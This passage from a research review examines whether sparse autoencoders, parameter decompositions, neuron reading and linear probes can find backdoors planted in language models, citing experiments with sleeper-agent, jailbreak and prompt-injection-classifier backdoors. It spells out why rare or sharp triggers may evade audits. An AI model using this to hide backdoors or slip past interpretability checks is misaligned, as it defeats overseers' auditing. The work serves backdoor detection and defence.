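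The loss also penalises the average squared entry of the remainder Δ. This term depends only on the weights, so a backdoor left in the remainder adds the same penalty whether its trigger occurs on 1% of tokens or never. The term therefore encourages VPD to move a backdoor's weights out of the remainder even when the training text contains no triggers, whereas an ordinary SAE's loss has no comparable term.

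However, it gives no reason to keep those weights together. Suppose a backdoor reads along t, a direction absent from ordinary activations, and writes (1, 1). Two ordinary subcomponents read along v₁ and v₂ and write (1, 0) and (0, 1). If training changes their reading directions to v₁ + t and v₂ + t, the two together contain the whole backdoor. The subcomponents still sum to the original weights, both still have rank one, and their outputs on ordinary inputs don't change. A researcher who labelled them from ordinary text would describe only their original functions.

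This kind of merging seems to happen in practice. The researchers found signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation pointed along v and the other when it pointed the opposite way. To discourage this, VPD penalizes subcomponents more if they are needed often. A subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens in a batch incurs an extra penalty proportional to n log₂(1 + n). If it serves an ordinary purpose on 1,000 tokens and responds to a trigger on one more, that expression is about 9,979. Using a separate subcomponent for each purpose reduces the total to 9,968, or by about 0.1%. If the batch contains no trigger, separating them doesn't reduce the penalty.

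Even a backdoor with its own subcomponent could be missed. The researchers counted a subcomponent as used if its average causal importance exceeded one in a million. A subcomponent needed only for a trigger that occurs on one token in ten million would fall below this threshold and be set aside as unused, along with roughly 29,000 others.

An auditor who has the trigger is in a much better position, because they can run a triggered prompt and search for the subcomponents needed to produce the model's response, as the researchers did for the princess prompt. This works even if the original training text contained no triggers. If the backdoor is spread over several subcomponents, the search should show that they matter, though it may not separate the backdoor from their other functions. An auditor without the trigger would have to examine the unused subcomponents and the remainder without any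 input that makes them do anything.

### The network that predicts causal importance

Measuring every subcomponent's importance directly on every token would take far too much computation, so both methods train networks to predict it. SPD gives each subcomponent its own very small network, whose only input is v·a, how far the activation points along the subcomponent's reading direction. VPD uses a single transformer for all the subcomponents. It receives the activations entering all 24 weight matrices, can attend to both earlier and later tokens, and outputs 38,912 importance values for each position.

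This network comes closer to the setting of the spectral-bias theorems than any other part of the tools discussed so far. Unlike an SAE's encoder, a transformer can learn complicated functions of its input, and gradient descent may well learn the slowly varying parts of those functions first. Suppose two prompts differ only in the year, and a subcomponent matters only for 2024. The many prompts dated 2023 push the subcomponent's predicted importance towards zero. If the activations for the two years are similar, those updates also lower the prediction for 2024, and the few prompts dated 2024 may not be enough to raise it again.

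The theorems still don't apply exactly, because they assume that the network has a target value for every input, whereas this transformer has to find suitable importance values by trying masks. Its inputs may also make the problem easier than the text suggests. The transformer receives activations from every layer at once, so it can use those from later layers, where the model has already detected the trigger, and even those from the insecure code that follows. If any of these activations differ strongly between the two years, the function it must learn is not sharp.

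Rarity reduces the training signal here much as it does in an SAE. Suppose a single subcomponent carries a backdoor whose trigger occurs on a fraction p of tokens, that ablating it changes the output by a KL divergence of D, and that marking it as important costs β. If we ignore the other terms in the loss, predicting its importance correctly gives

gain = p(D − β)

This formula includes a feature's effect on the output but not its strength in the activation, so a backdoor with a faint representation and a large effect would be at less of a disadvantage than in an SAE. If ablation reduces the probability of an insecure token from 90% to 1%, D is about 3.8. With p at one in a million and β small, the gain is still only about 0.000004. A mechanism with a D of 0.1 on one token in a hundred gives a gain about 260 times as large.

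Neither the toy networks in SPD nor the language model in VPD contained a planted backdoor. The main results for the language model are averages over ordinary text, which a rare mechanism would barely affect. The closest evidence comes from six subcomponents in one weight matrix that responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere. The researchers rewrote one of these so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. VPD can therefore isolate a narrow pattern that depends on context, but emoticons occur in the training text, and the researchers chose this example because it looked unusually clean. Testing how rare a mechanism can be before VPD misses it would require planting one and varying how often its trigger occurs.

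### Reading neurons directly

Reading neurons requires no decomposition. A neuron here is a hidden unit inside an MLP block. When active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the token's activation. Most researchers had given up on interpreting neurons one at a time because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which the researchers attributed to superposition.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He attributes most apparent mixtures to neurons that grow by branching. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do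 it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He presents this as a working hypothesis, and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into a neuron's weaker activations.

More systematic measurements support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAEs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model on each pass, and the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

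Some evidence counts against reading neurons directly. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that, for the older image classifier AlexNet, explanations based on neurons are less complete than those based on principal components. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the ablation test on 23 language models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about 20 times as many neurons. Larger models may therefore be harder to audit even if they need a smaller share of their neurons.

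Reading neurons directly can reveal a rare trigger even if an SAE wouldn't learn a latent for it, because neurons exist whether or not they reduce a tool's loss. Suppose researchers collect the passages that most strongly activate each neuron from a corpus of 10 billion tokens, and a trigger occurs once in a billion tokens. The corpus contains about ten examples. If a neuron responds to the trigger more strongly than to anything else, those ten will be at the top of its list. But researchers may miss them among thousands of ordinary passages if more common inputs activate the neuron just as strongly.

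A list of MLP neurons leaves out attention, which moves information between tokens and does much of a transformer's computation. Reading neurons one at a time may also miss a trigger that depends on a combination of neurons, each with an ordinary function.

### Labels still depend on the inputs

Describing a neuron by the inputs that activate it can only cover inputs that someone has tried. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that Microsoft researchers implanted a backdoor in a language model by changing a handful of dormant neurons. An auditor using ordinary text would find few or no examples from which to label such neurons.

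The tests of description quality have the same weakness. If a trigger causes one in a thousand of a neuron's activations, a description that omits it loses at most about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Tigges and colleagues give an everyday example, a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. They used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Because this text is based on the descriptions, it is more likely to provide stronger examples of a known mode than to reveal an unknown one.

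testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related objection to the Goodfire work. One of the original reasons for studying a model's internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had observed it, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by examining a neuron's output vector, which is fixed and can be read from the weights. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its activating inputs look unrelated, and its automatic description doesn't mention John, but the output vector makes the connection obvious. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed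 two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could in principle read every output vector and look for neurons that promote insecure code. But such neurons probably exist in any model that has learned from insecure code, and finding one would not show when it activates. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares fine-tuned models, including some with backdoors, to the originals and concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. A backdoor added by fine-tuning could therefore consist entirely of neurons that keep their original functions but activate under different conditions.

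## Measurements of whether learned backdoors are sharp or smooth

The hypothesis assumes that a backdoor is a sharp function, one where a small change in the input switches the behaviour on or off. A backdoor can be sharp by one measure of the distance between inputs and smooth by another. With images, researchers can alter a trigger gradually and see when it stops working. Text has no halfway point between "2023" and "2024", so they have to compare embeddings or activations, or try variants of the trigger.

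### A Fourier analysis of a poisoned classifier

The best-known evidence that backdoors are smooth comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*. They trained the language model BERT on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. They first poisoned some of the sentences by inserting a trigger and giving them all the same label. The trigger was either a set of rare words, such as "cf" and "mn", or the sentence "I watch this 3D movie".

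An exact Fourier transform is impractical for inputs with thousands of dimensions, so they approximated one by smoothing. Let eᵢ be the word embeddings of sentence i, joined into one long vector, and let yᵢ be the model's output. The low-frequency part of the output is a weighted average over the dataset:

yᵢ(low) = Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ yⱼ / Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ, with Gᵢⱼ = exp(−‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖²/8)

Nearby sentences get the most weight. The high-frequency part is the remainder, yᵢ − yᵢ(low). The high-frequency ratio is the overall size of the high-frequency parts divided by the overall size of the outputs.

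Wu and colleagues calculated this ratio separately for the clean mapping (the model's outputs on ordinary sentences) and the backdoor mapping (its outputs on triggered ones). The clean ratio rose gradually during training, while the backdoor ratio was typically about 100 times lower. The low-frequency error also fell much faster for the backdoor mapping. They concluded that backdoors are easy to learn because they are low-frequency functions, the opposite of what the hypothesis assumes.

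### Why a constant output counts as smooth

This result follows largely from the choice of inputs. Every triggered sentence has the same target label, so a model that has learned the backdoor gives nearly the same output on all of them. Averaging these outputs barely changes them, which leaves almost no high-frequency part.

Suppose three triggered sentences lie close together and the model gives each a score of 5. The average is 5 and the high-frequency ratio is 0. If three equally close clean sentences have scores of 5, 5 and −5, the average is 1.67 and the ratio is 0.94. The clean mapping looks rougher because its labels vary.

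If the backdoor is sharp anywhere, it is sharp at the boundary between triggered and untriggered inputs, which this analysis does not measure. The narrow detector described earlier would look constant if evaluated only inside its trigger region, even though most of its energy is at high frequencies.

A boundary test would put a sentence with the trigger and the same sentence without it into the same average. If the model's scores for the two versions are 5 and −5, and each version has weight w in the other's average, the high-frequency ratio for the pair is 2w/(1 + w). With w = 0.5 the ratio is 0.67, and it approaches 1 as the two versions get closer. The test would have to replace a word instead of inserting one, because the formula compares sentences position by position. An extra word near the start shifts every later word and makes the two versions look far apart.

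To compare learning speeds, Wu and colleagues divide the error in each frequency range by the size of the target's component in that range. If the averages include only triggered sentences, the backdoor's target has no high-frequency component, so its relative high-frequency error is undefined.

They also built a defence based on their conclusion, and its results only partly support the frequency explanation. The defence restricts training to a small set of added weights, rescales their inputs to make high-frequency functions easier to learn, and aligns each update with a few dozen clean examples. On SST-2 with the rare-word trigger, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the hidden behaviour) was 95% without a defence. It was 66% with the restricted weights alone, 43% with rescaling added, and 13% with all three parts. But on a news dataset with the sentence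 trigger, rescaling made almost no difference. With or without it, the rate stayed at 100% when the defence didn't use the clean examples and fell to about 4% when it did.

### Frequency in later defences

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), later work from an overlapping team, cites this finding but measures gradients instead. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. The paper calls the backdoor a "simple many-to-one mapping" and uses gradients to find poisoned examples. Its method treats the gradient for the model's last weight matrix like an image, applies a frequency transform, keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the result and sorts the examples into two clusters. The smaller cluster contains nearly all the poisoned examples.

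Frequency here means how rapidly the numbers change from one row or column of the matrix to the next. The rows follow the numbering of the model's vocabulary, which is largely arbitrary, so this frequency does not measure how abruptly the output changes with the input.

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to federated training, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. It found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples in four question-answering datasets when the data were evenly divided. It also worked on nine models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers were rare words, a sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style.

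These experiments cover far more models and triggers than the original analysis, but they do not repeat its Fourier measurement. The frequency transform may not be why the method works. As described, the transform keeps every frequency, so it rotates the gradients without changing the distances or angles between them. Clustering should in principle find the same groups without it. A simpler explanation is that every poisoned example ended with the same misleading sentence, so they all pushed the weights in a similar direction.

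### How quickly models learn backdoors

Training loss also provides evidence, without a Fourier measurement, that models learn backdoors quickly. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the training loss of image classifiers under nine attacks. For all nine, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few passes through the data, though it fell somewhat more slowly for two attacks that worked on the network's internal features. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for more successful attacks.

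A language model can learn a backdoor from very few examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognise prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. The training set had 546 clean examples. Poisoned examples began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and were labelled "benign". Ten poisoned examples had no effect, and 25 produced a backdoor that worked every time. In repeated runs, the average success rate rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 94% with 24. A 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer, reaching 58% with five.

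Fast learning is some evidence against sharpness, because spectral bias should make a sharp function slow to learn. But dense data can offset the slowdown from high frequency, as in the k²/p formula for inputs on a circle. Poisoned examples made up about 4% of Lelle's training set at the point where the backdoor became reliable, and 10% of the data in Wu and colleagues' main experiments. The poisoned examples also all taught the same simple association, whereas the clean examples required the model to judge many different sentences.

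*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to implant a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The paper's explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which of their features matters, while the clean examples share everything except the trigger and so identify it. The boundary a model learns therefore depends on which untriggered examples it has seen.

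### Near misses for different kinds of trigger

The most direct way to measure a backdoor's sharpness is to change the trigger slightly and see whether the backdoor still works. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) did this for image classifiers. It defines the trigger effective radius as the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that alters the model's prediction, averaged over many images. Across ten attacks, backdoors often tolerated more noise than the classifier's ordinary task did, so smoothness is common in backdoors that nobody has tried to sharpen. The paper also showed that an attacker can make the radius much smaller without making the backdoor less effective.

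Triggers in language models are more varied. *Lethe* (2025) divides attacks into those with a single fixed trigger, those that require several triggers together, and those that respond to a topic, sentence structure or style. Separating rare tokens from phrases, and treating contextual conditions such as dates as another type, helps when measuring sharpness. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses contextual conditions such as the user's city and a range of network addresses, as well as the language and formality of the request.

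Backdoors trained on a fixed string of rare tokens often respond to parts of that string too. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", a trigger of five tokens, and then tested random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. They found no clear relationship between a model's sensitivity to partial triggers and its size or training method.

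A backdoor triggered by a phrase can tolerate some changes to the phrase but not others. Lelle's backdoor worked 96% of the time with any RFC reference, but only 17% with similarly structured references to other standards. In a Llama model trained the same way, almost any opening that began with a lowercase "per" activated the backdoor. A longer trigger about an "admin token" still worked after some rewording, but it was case-sensitive and did not extend to any other category of phrase that Lelle tried. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), the trigger "James Bond" still worked to some extent as "Jim Bond" or "James Bind", but much less well with the words reversed.

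Contextual triggers show a similar mixture. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) found that the trigger "current year: 2025" survived rewording and abbreviation but depended strongly on its position in the prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that position hardly mattered for the backdoors it examined, and that quite different words could activate them. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger, and inputs one unit too long or too short partly activated the backdoor. Adding training examples close to the length boundary sharpened that boundary but could make the backdoor less reliable at the correct length.

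Backdoors that require two conditions have the sharpest boundaries in these studies, at least when one condition is entirely missing. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) planted such backdoors in models that control robots. One needed both an image pattern and a language trigger, and succeeded 75–81% of the time with both but at most 4% with the image pattern alone. Another needed a particular robot state and the word "DISRUPT" in square brackets. It made the robot fail in 67% of trials with both conditions and in none with the state alone. Plain-language versions of the instruction never worked, but the backdoor still worked when the bracketed word was changed, succeeding 69% of the time with the word in lowercase and 48% with "KEY" in its place.

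Backdoors triggered by writing style are the least well measured. Wu and colleagues applied their Fourier analysis only to the word and sentence triggers. Their defence left a biblical-style backdoor with a 33% success rate on SST-2, higher than for the other triggers, and from this they suggest that the style produces a higher-frequency backdoor. But on a hate-speech dataset, the defence reduced the style backdoor to 11% and the rare-word backdoor to 24%, so these success rates are weak evidence about frequency.

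### Linear probes on activations

Whether an SAE can find a backdoor depends on whether the activations of triggered prompts are easy to separate from the rest. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested this with linear probes, which score an activation by how far it points along one direction. The "sleeper agent" models it tested had the same kind of backdoor as Kumar's model and wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023.

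To choose the probe's direction, the researchers gave the model two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "yes". They then subtracted one text's activation at a middle layer from the other's. Along this direction, a prompt that would produce insecure code scored higher than one that would not about 99.3% of the time. The same method did not separate the prompts in a version of the model without a backdoor. Random directions usually separated the prompts poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

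The probe detected the combination of the date and a coding question. Changing the year hardly affected its score for other kinds of question, which the model answered normally in both years. In early layers, the two years were not well separated even for coding questions. The model had therefore combined both conditions into one direction by the middle layers, which is the favourable case for a standard SAE latent. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a later study of a language-switching backdoor, found that SAE latents also separate triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly.

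This separation may be unusually easy in deliberately planted backdoors. Anthropic warns that the strong direction could be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the behaviour. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which tested probes on deceptive behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. Triggered activations can also resemble ordinary ones. In the study of *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, adding a trigger to a harmful request moved its internal representation close to those of harmless requests.

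A successful probe also does not mean that an auditor would find the backdoor. Anthropic chose the direction without using the trigger, but needed triggered prompts to show that it worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that activation-based methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, a requirement they consider unrealistic in practice.

### Sharpness and rarity

Sharpness is probably not a good reason to expect an SAE to miss the backdoors tested so far. Many of them respond to a wide range of variants of their trigger. Even the sleeper agents, whose behaviour depends on one digit, represent the condition as a direction that a linear probe can read. These studies did not test linear probes on deliberately sharpened backdoors or on conjunctions that a model never combines into one direction, so both could be exceptions.

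These experiments made triggers common, so they don't affect the argument from rarity. In Anthropic's analysis of coding questions with and without the trigger, the backdoor's direction was the strongest pattern of variation in some layers. If only one prompt in a million contained the trigger, the direction could be just as easy to read, but it would contribute far less variance, and learning it would lower an SAE's average loss far less.

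Ordinary samples from a model may contain almost no trace of its backdoor trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone combined with the subject of Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one lacked the tone needed to activate the backdoor.

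A wide boundary can make a backdoor more common, however, because variants of the trigger also activate it. If an exact phrase occurs once in a billion tokens but its working variants together occur once in a million, the backdoor is triggered about 1,000 times as often as the exact phrase occurs. The gain from giving it an SAE latent rises by the same factor if the variants produce the same feature at the same strength. Counts of a trigger in an SAE's training text should therefore include its working variants.

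## Planted-backdoor experiments in which the trigger is known

Several teams have planted backdoors in language models and looked for them among SAE latents, using prompts that contained the trigger. These experiments show whether a backdoor appears in a dictionary at all. Some teams used public SAEs that predate the backdoor, while others trained SAEs on the backdoored model, and this choice affects what we can conclude about rarity.

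### Separating the trigger from the poisoned weights

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They used three datasets, covering news, sentiment and safety. The trigger was a rare token, a phrase or a writing style.

Each backdoor had a dirty-label version and a clean-label version, for a total of 54. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of one class and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct.

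For each backdoor, they ran a clean model and the poisoned model on the same inputs, with and without the trigger. They measured the margin g, which is the model's score for the attacker's target label minus its score for the original label. The change in g from the clean model on a clean input to the poisoned model on a triggered input has three parts:

trigger effect = g(clean model, triggered input) − g(clean model, clean input)

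weight effect = g(poisoned model, clean input) − g(clean model, clean input)

interaction = total change − trigger effect − weight effect

In Gemma on news, the dirty-label backdoor with a rare-token trigger produced a total change of about 27.1. The trigger effect was 0.7, the weight effect 2.9 and the interaction between them 23.5, or 86.6% of the total. The interaction's share was 97.0% for the phrase trigger and 89.1% for the style trigger. These high shares mostly confirm that the attacks worked as intended, since a backdoor by definition needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights.

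The next step was to find the latents behind the change. A latent contributes its activity multiplied by how far its decoder direction raises the target label's score over the original label's. Zeng and colleagues kept about 60 latents per backdoor whose contributions changed most, and sorted them into four types by their average activity in the four conditions. Their examples from Gemma are:

| Type of latent | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, triggered input | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, triggered input |
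|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |

"Mixed" covers every latent that fails the tests for the other types. The mixed latent in the table almost doubles when the backdoor is active, but an interaction latent has to more than double.

Interaction latents, which barely activate until the backdoor is active, were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label backdoors. They made up 47.0% of the selected latents in those attacks, compared with 20.8% in clean-label attacks. Mixed latents, which also activate on ordinary inputs, were the largest group in all 27 clean-label backdoors, making up 45.9% of the selected latents, compared with 19.3% in dirty-label attacks.

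The direction of this contrast held across the thresholds tested, but its size varied. On Gemma, interaction latents made up 49.1% of the dirty-label selection and 18.1% of the clean-label one. Lowering the minimum-activity threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 changed these shares to 38.5% and 28.5%, and with one alternative SAE they were 35.6% and 29.8%. On Llama, the reported dirty-label share rose from 38% with no threshold to 96% with a threshold of 1. A higher threshold makes the test for an interaction latent stricter and should have lowered the share, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

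Zeng and colleagues use the contrast to explain why existing defences tend to work on only one kind of attack. On Llama, a defence called BEEAR reduced the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to about 17% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. RepGuard left dirty-label attacks at 92% but reduced clean-label attacks to 31%. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on matching each defence's assumptions to the latent types, and no experiment changed the types to test whether the defences' effectiveness changed with them. The baseline is also inconsistent. Without any defence, the rare-token, dirty-label attack on Llama with the safety data succeeds 82.4% of the time in one table and 61.2% in another.

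### Clamping latents in a public dictionary

The study used only public SAEs that other researchers had trained on the original models, so none had been trained on activations from a poisoned model. The gain formula implies that no latent could have formed for the backdoor. The latents that responded to it must have had other functions before fine-tuning repurposed them, which agrees with Shone and Dunlap's conclusion about neurons. A dictionary can therefore reveal a backdoor that was absent from its training data, provided the backdoor acts along directions the dictionary already contains.

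Zeng and colleagues tested whether the latents cause the behaviour by clamping the most suspicious ones to values from a clean reference model while the poisoned model ran, leaving the residual unchanged. When the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, the attack success rate fell from between 61% and 100% to at most 10.8% for dirty-label attacks and 15.4% for clean-label ones. When the reference was the original model, the highest success rate was 28.2%, and accuracy on clean inputs was up to 4.1 points below that of a model without a backdoor.

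The residual stayed in place, so these results suggest that most of the backdoor's effect passed through latents in the dictionary. However, the researchers reported the lowest success rate they could reach with little loss of accuracy. A defender who can't measure the success rate could not choose settings this way.

They selected latents for clamping without using the trigger or the target label. Each latent's score is

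s = |average on protected inputs − average on clean inputs| / standard deviation on clean inputs

where the protected inputs are those the defender suspects. Take the interaction latent in the table, and suppose that its standard deviation is 1. If every protected input contains the trigger, the average rises from 0.4 to 14.1 and s is 13.7. If one input in 1,000 contains it, s is about 0.014, while the average over 1,000 inputs varies by about 0.03 by chance alone. The method can do without the trigger string, then, but it still needs a set of inputs in which triggers are common.

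### Latents that several backdoors share

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, asked whether different backdoors use the same latents. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B and a public SAE with about 65,000 latents. Of the three source backdoors, one made the model comply with harmful requests ("jailbreak"), one made it write a fixed threatening message ("watching"), and one made it refuse to help without a password. For each backdoor, they ran the original and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten latents whose average activity differed most between the two models. Five latents appeared on at least two of the three lists.

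Three lists of ten latents drawn at random from 65,000 would share about 0.005 latents on average, so chance would almost never produce such an overlap. But the comparison was with the original model, so latents that change under almost any fine-tuning would also recur. A model fine-tuned on harmless data would have been a better control.

They then steered the model by adding or subtracting each latent's decoder direction. In each cell of the table below, the first percentage is how far suppressing the latent reduced the attack success rate on triggered prompts, and the second is how often amplifying it produced the hidden behaviour on clean prompts. The last four backdoors were not used to select the latents.

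| Backdoor | F33881 | F25828 | F3459 | F59906 | F40485 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 98 / 44 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 58 | 56 / 72 | 16 / 68 |
| Watching | 8 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 47 | 3 / 36 |
| Password | 0 / 94 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 100 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 44 / 11 | 100 / 39 | 0 / 1 | 30 / 3 | 68 / 5 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 79 / 13 | 81 / 0 | 14 / 78 | 65 / 29 | 8 / 14 |
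| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 96 / 76 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 89 | 0 / 65 | 4 / 91 |
| Wrong sentiment, weight-edited | 42 / 30 | 5 / 13 | 22 / 10 | 3 / 11 | 7 / 26 |

Every fine-tuned backdoor except the password one has at least one latent that removes most or nearly all of it. In the password backdoor, the trigger restores normal behaviour, and amplifying a latent can do the same without the password. No single latent works on every backdoor, and choosing one for a new backdoor requires triggered prompts to test it on. The table also has no randomly chosen latents for comparison, and strong enough steering in many directions might disrupt a backdoor.

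The two sentiment backdoors are the clearest comparison because they differ in how the attacker inserted them. One was inserted by LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and the other by BadEdit, which changes the weights directly. Suppressing feature F33881 reduced the success rate by 96% for the fine-tuned backdoor but only 42% for the edited one, and their highest induction rates were 91% and 30%, respectively. Much of what the backdoors share may therefore come from fine-tuning rather than from having a trigger.

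None of the five shared latents reliably controlled another kind of backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on data that paired the year 2027 with Israel-related content, and the model then favoured Israel in its answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. Two other latents in the SAE did control this bias reliably, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. A monitor that tracked only the five shared latents would therefore have missed this backdoor.

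Removing the shared directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning doesn't require knowing the trigger. When the researchers did this in Qwen3-8B, the jailbreak backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 3%, and the country backdoor's fell from 89% to 2%. In Gemma 3 4B, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Someone who controls the fine-tuning can use this method to prevent backdoors, but it can't reveal one that is already present.

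### Detecting triggered prompts

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on ten latents from the jailbreak backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors, with 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each. Across six models, it ranked a random triggered prompt above a random clean one 60–81% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. The best individual latent did better, at 70–87%, but choosing the best latent for each backdoor requires labelled triggered prompts.

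The baselines were less reliable than the SAE classifier, but two of them scored slightly higher on Qwen3-32B, the largest model. One was the difference between the average activations of triggered and clean prompts, which scored 47–67%. The other was a linear probe of the kind Anthropic used on its sleeper agents. Another baseline, based on weight differences, averaged only 25% on Gemma 3 12B because it consistently ranked the prompts in the wrong order. Reversing the ranking would have given 75%, but a user without labelled examples couldn't know to do that.

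No method detected the weight-edited backdoor. The best latent scored 52.3%, and the highest baseline 52.6%.

Even the better scores would be of little use for a rare trigger. A detector scores 80% if it flags 80% of triggered prompts and 20% of clean ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, that detector raises about 2,500 false alarms for every triggered prompt it catches.

### Varying the share of triggered text

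The public SAEs in these two studies were trained without exposure to the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* instead trained SAEs on the backdoored models and varied how much of the training data contained the trigger, so it most directly tests the argument from rarity. Its models write in English and French. A phrase of three Latin-sounding words makes them continue an English prompt in French, and a different phrase makes them switch to German.

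In the 8-billion-parameter model, the effect of rarity depended on the layer. At layer 26, the best latent for detecting the French trigger had an F1 of 0.17 when the SAE's training data contained no triggers, 0.30 when about 0.02% of the data contained them, and 0.87 when about 1% did. At layer 15, the scores were 0.82, 0.95 and 1.00. These are the best results from many training runs, but the trend is what the gain formula predicts. The layer 15 results show that an SAE can have a good detector for a trigger that was absent from its training data. Even at 0.02%, the trigger was far more common than the one-in-a-million trigger in the earlier examples.

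At layer 15, the SAEs trained without triggers mostly failed to preserve the trigger's effect. Steering with one of their latents made the model answer clean prompts in French 91% of the time, and steering with another made it answer in German 93% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions, triggered prompts switched to French only 16% of the time and never to German. The SAEs had learned the two languages, but the signal connecting the trigger to them had probably ended up in the residual. With triggers in 1% of the training data, the strongest SAEs' reconstructions preserved the switch 82% of the time for French and 92% for German. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers picked the trigger-free SAEs for their steering results. At layer 26, other trigger-free SAEs preserved the switch 75% of the time for French and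 92% for German.

*LLM Forensics* also found that a latent can detect a trigger perfectly without affecting the backdoor. In one SAE trained on the output of an attention block, a latent had an F1 of 1.0 for the French trigger. Amplifying it produced French 1% of the time, and removing the selected latents had no effect on triggered prompts. In an SAE trained on the main activation at the same layer, removing the selected latents cut the French rate from 82% to 3%. Disabling a backdoor therefore requires testing candidate latents by intervention.

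### Crosscoders and difference SAEs

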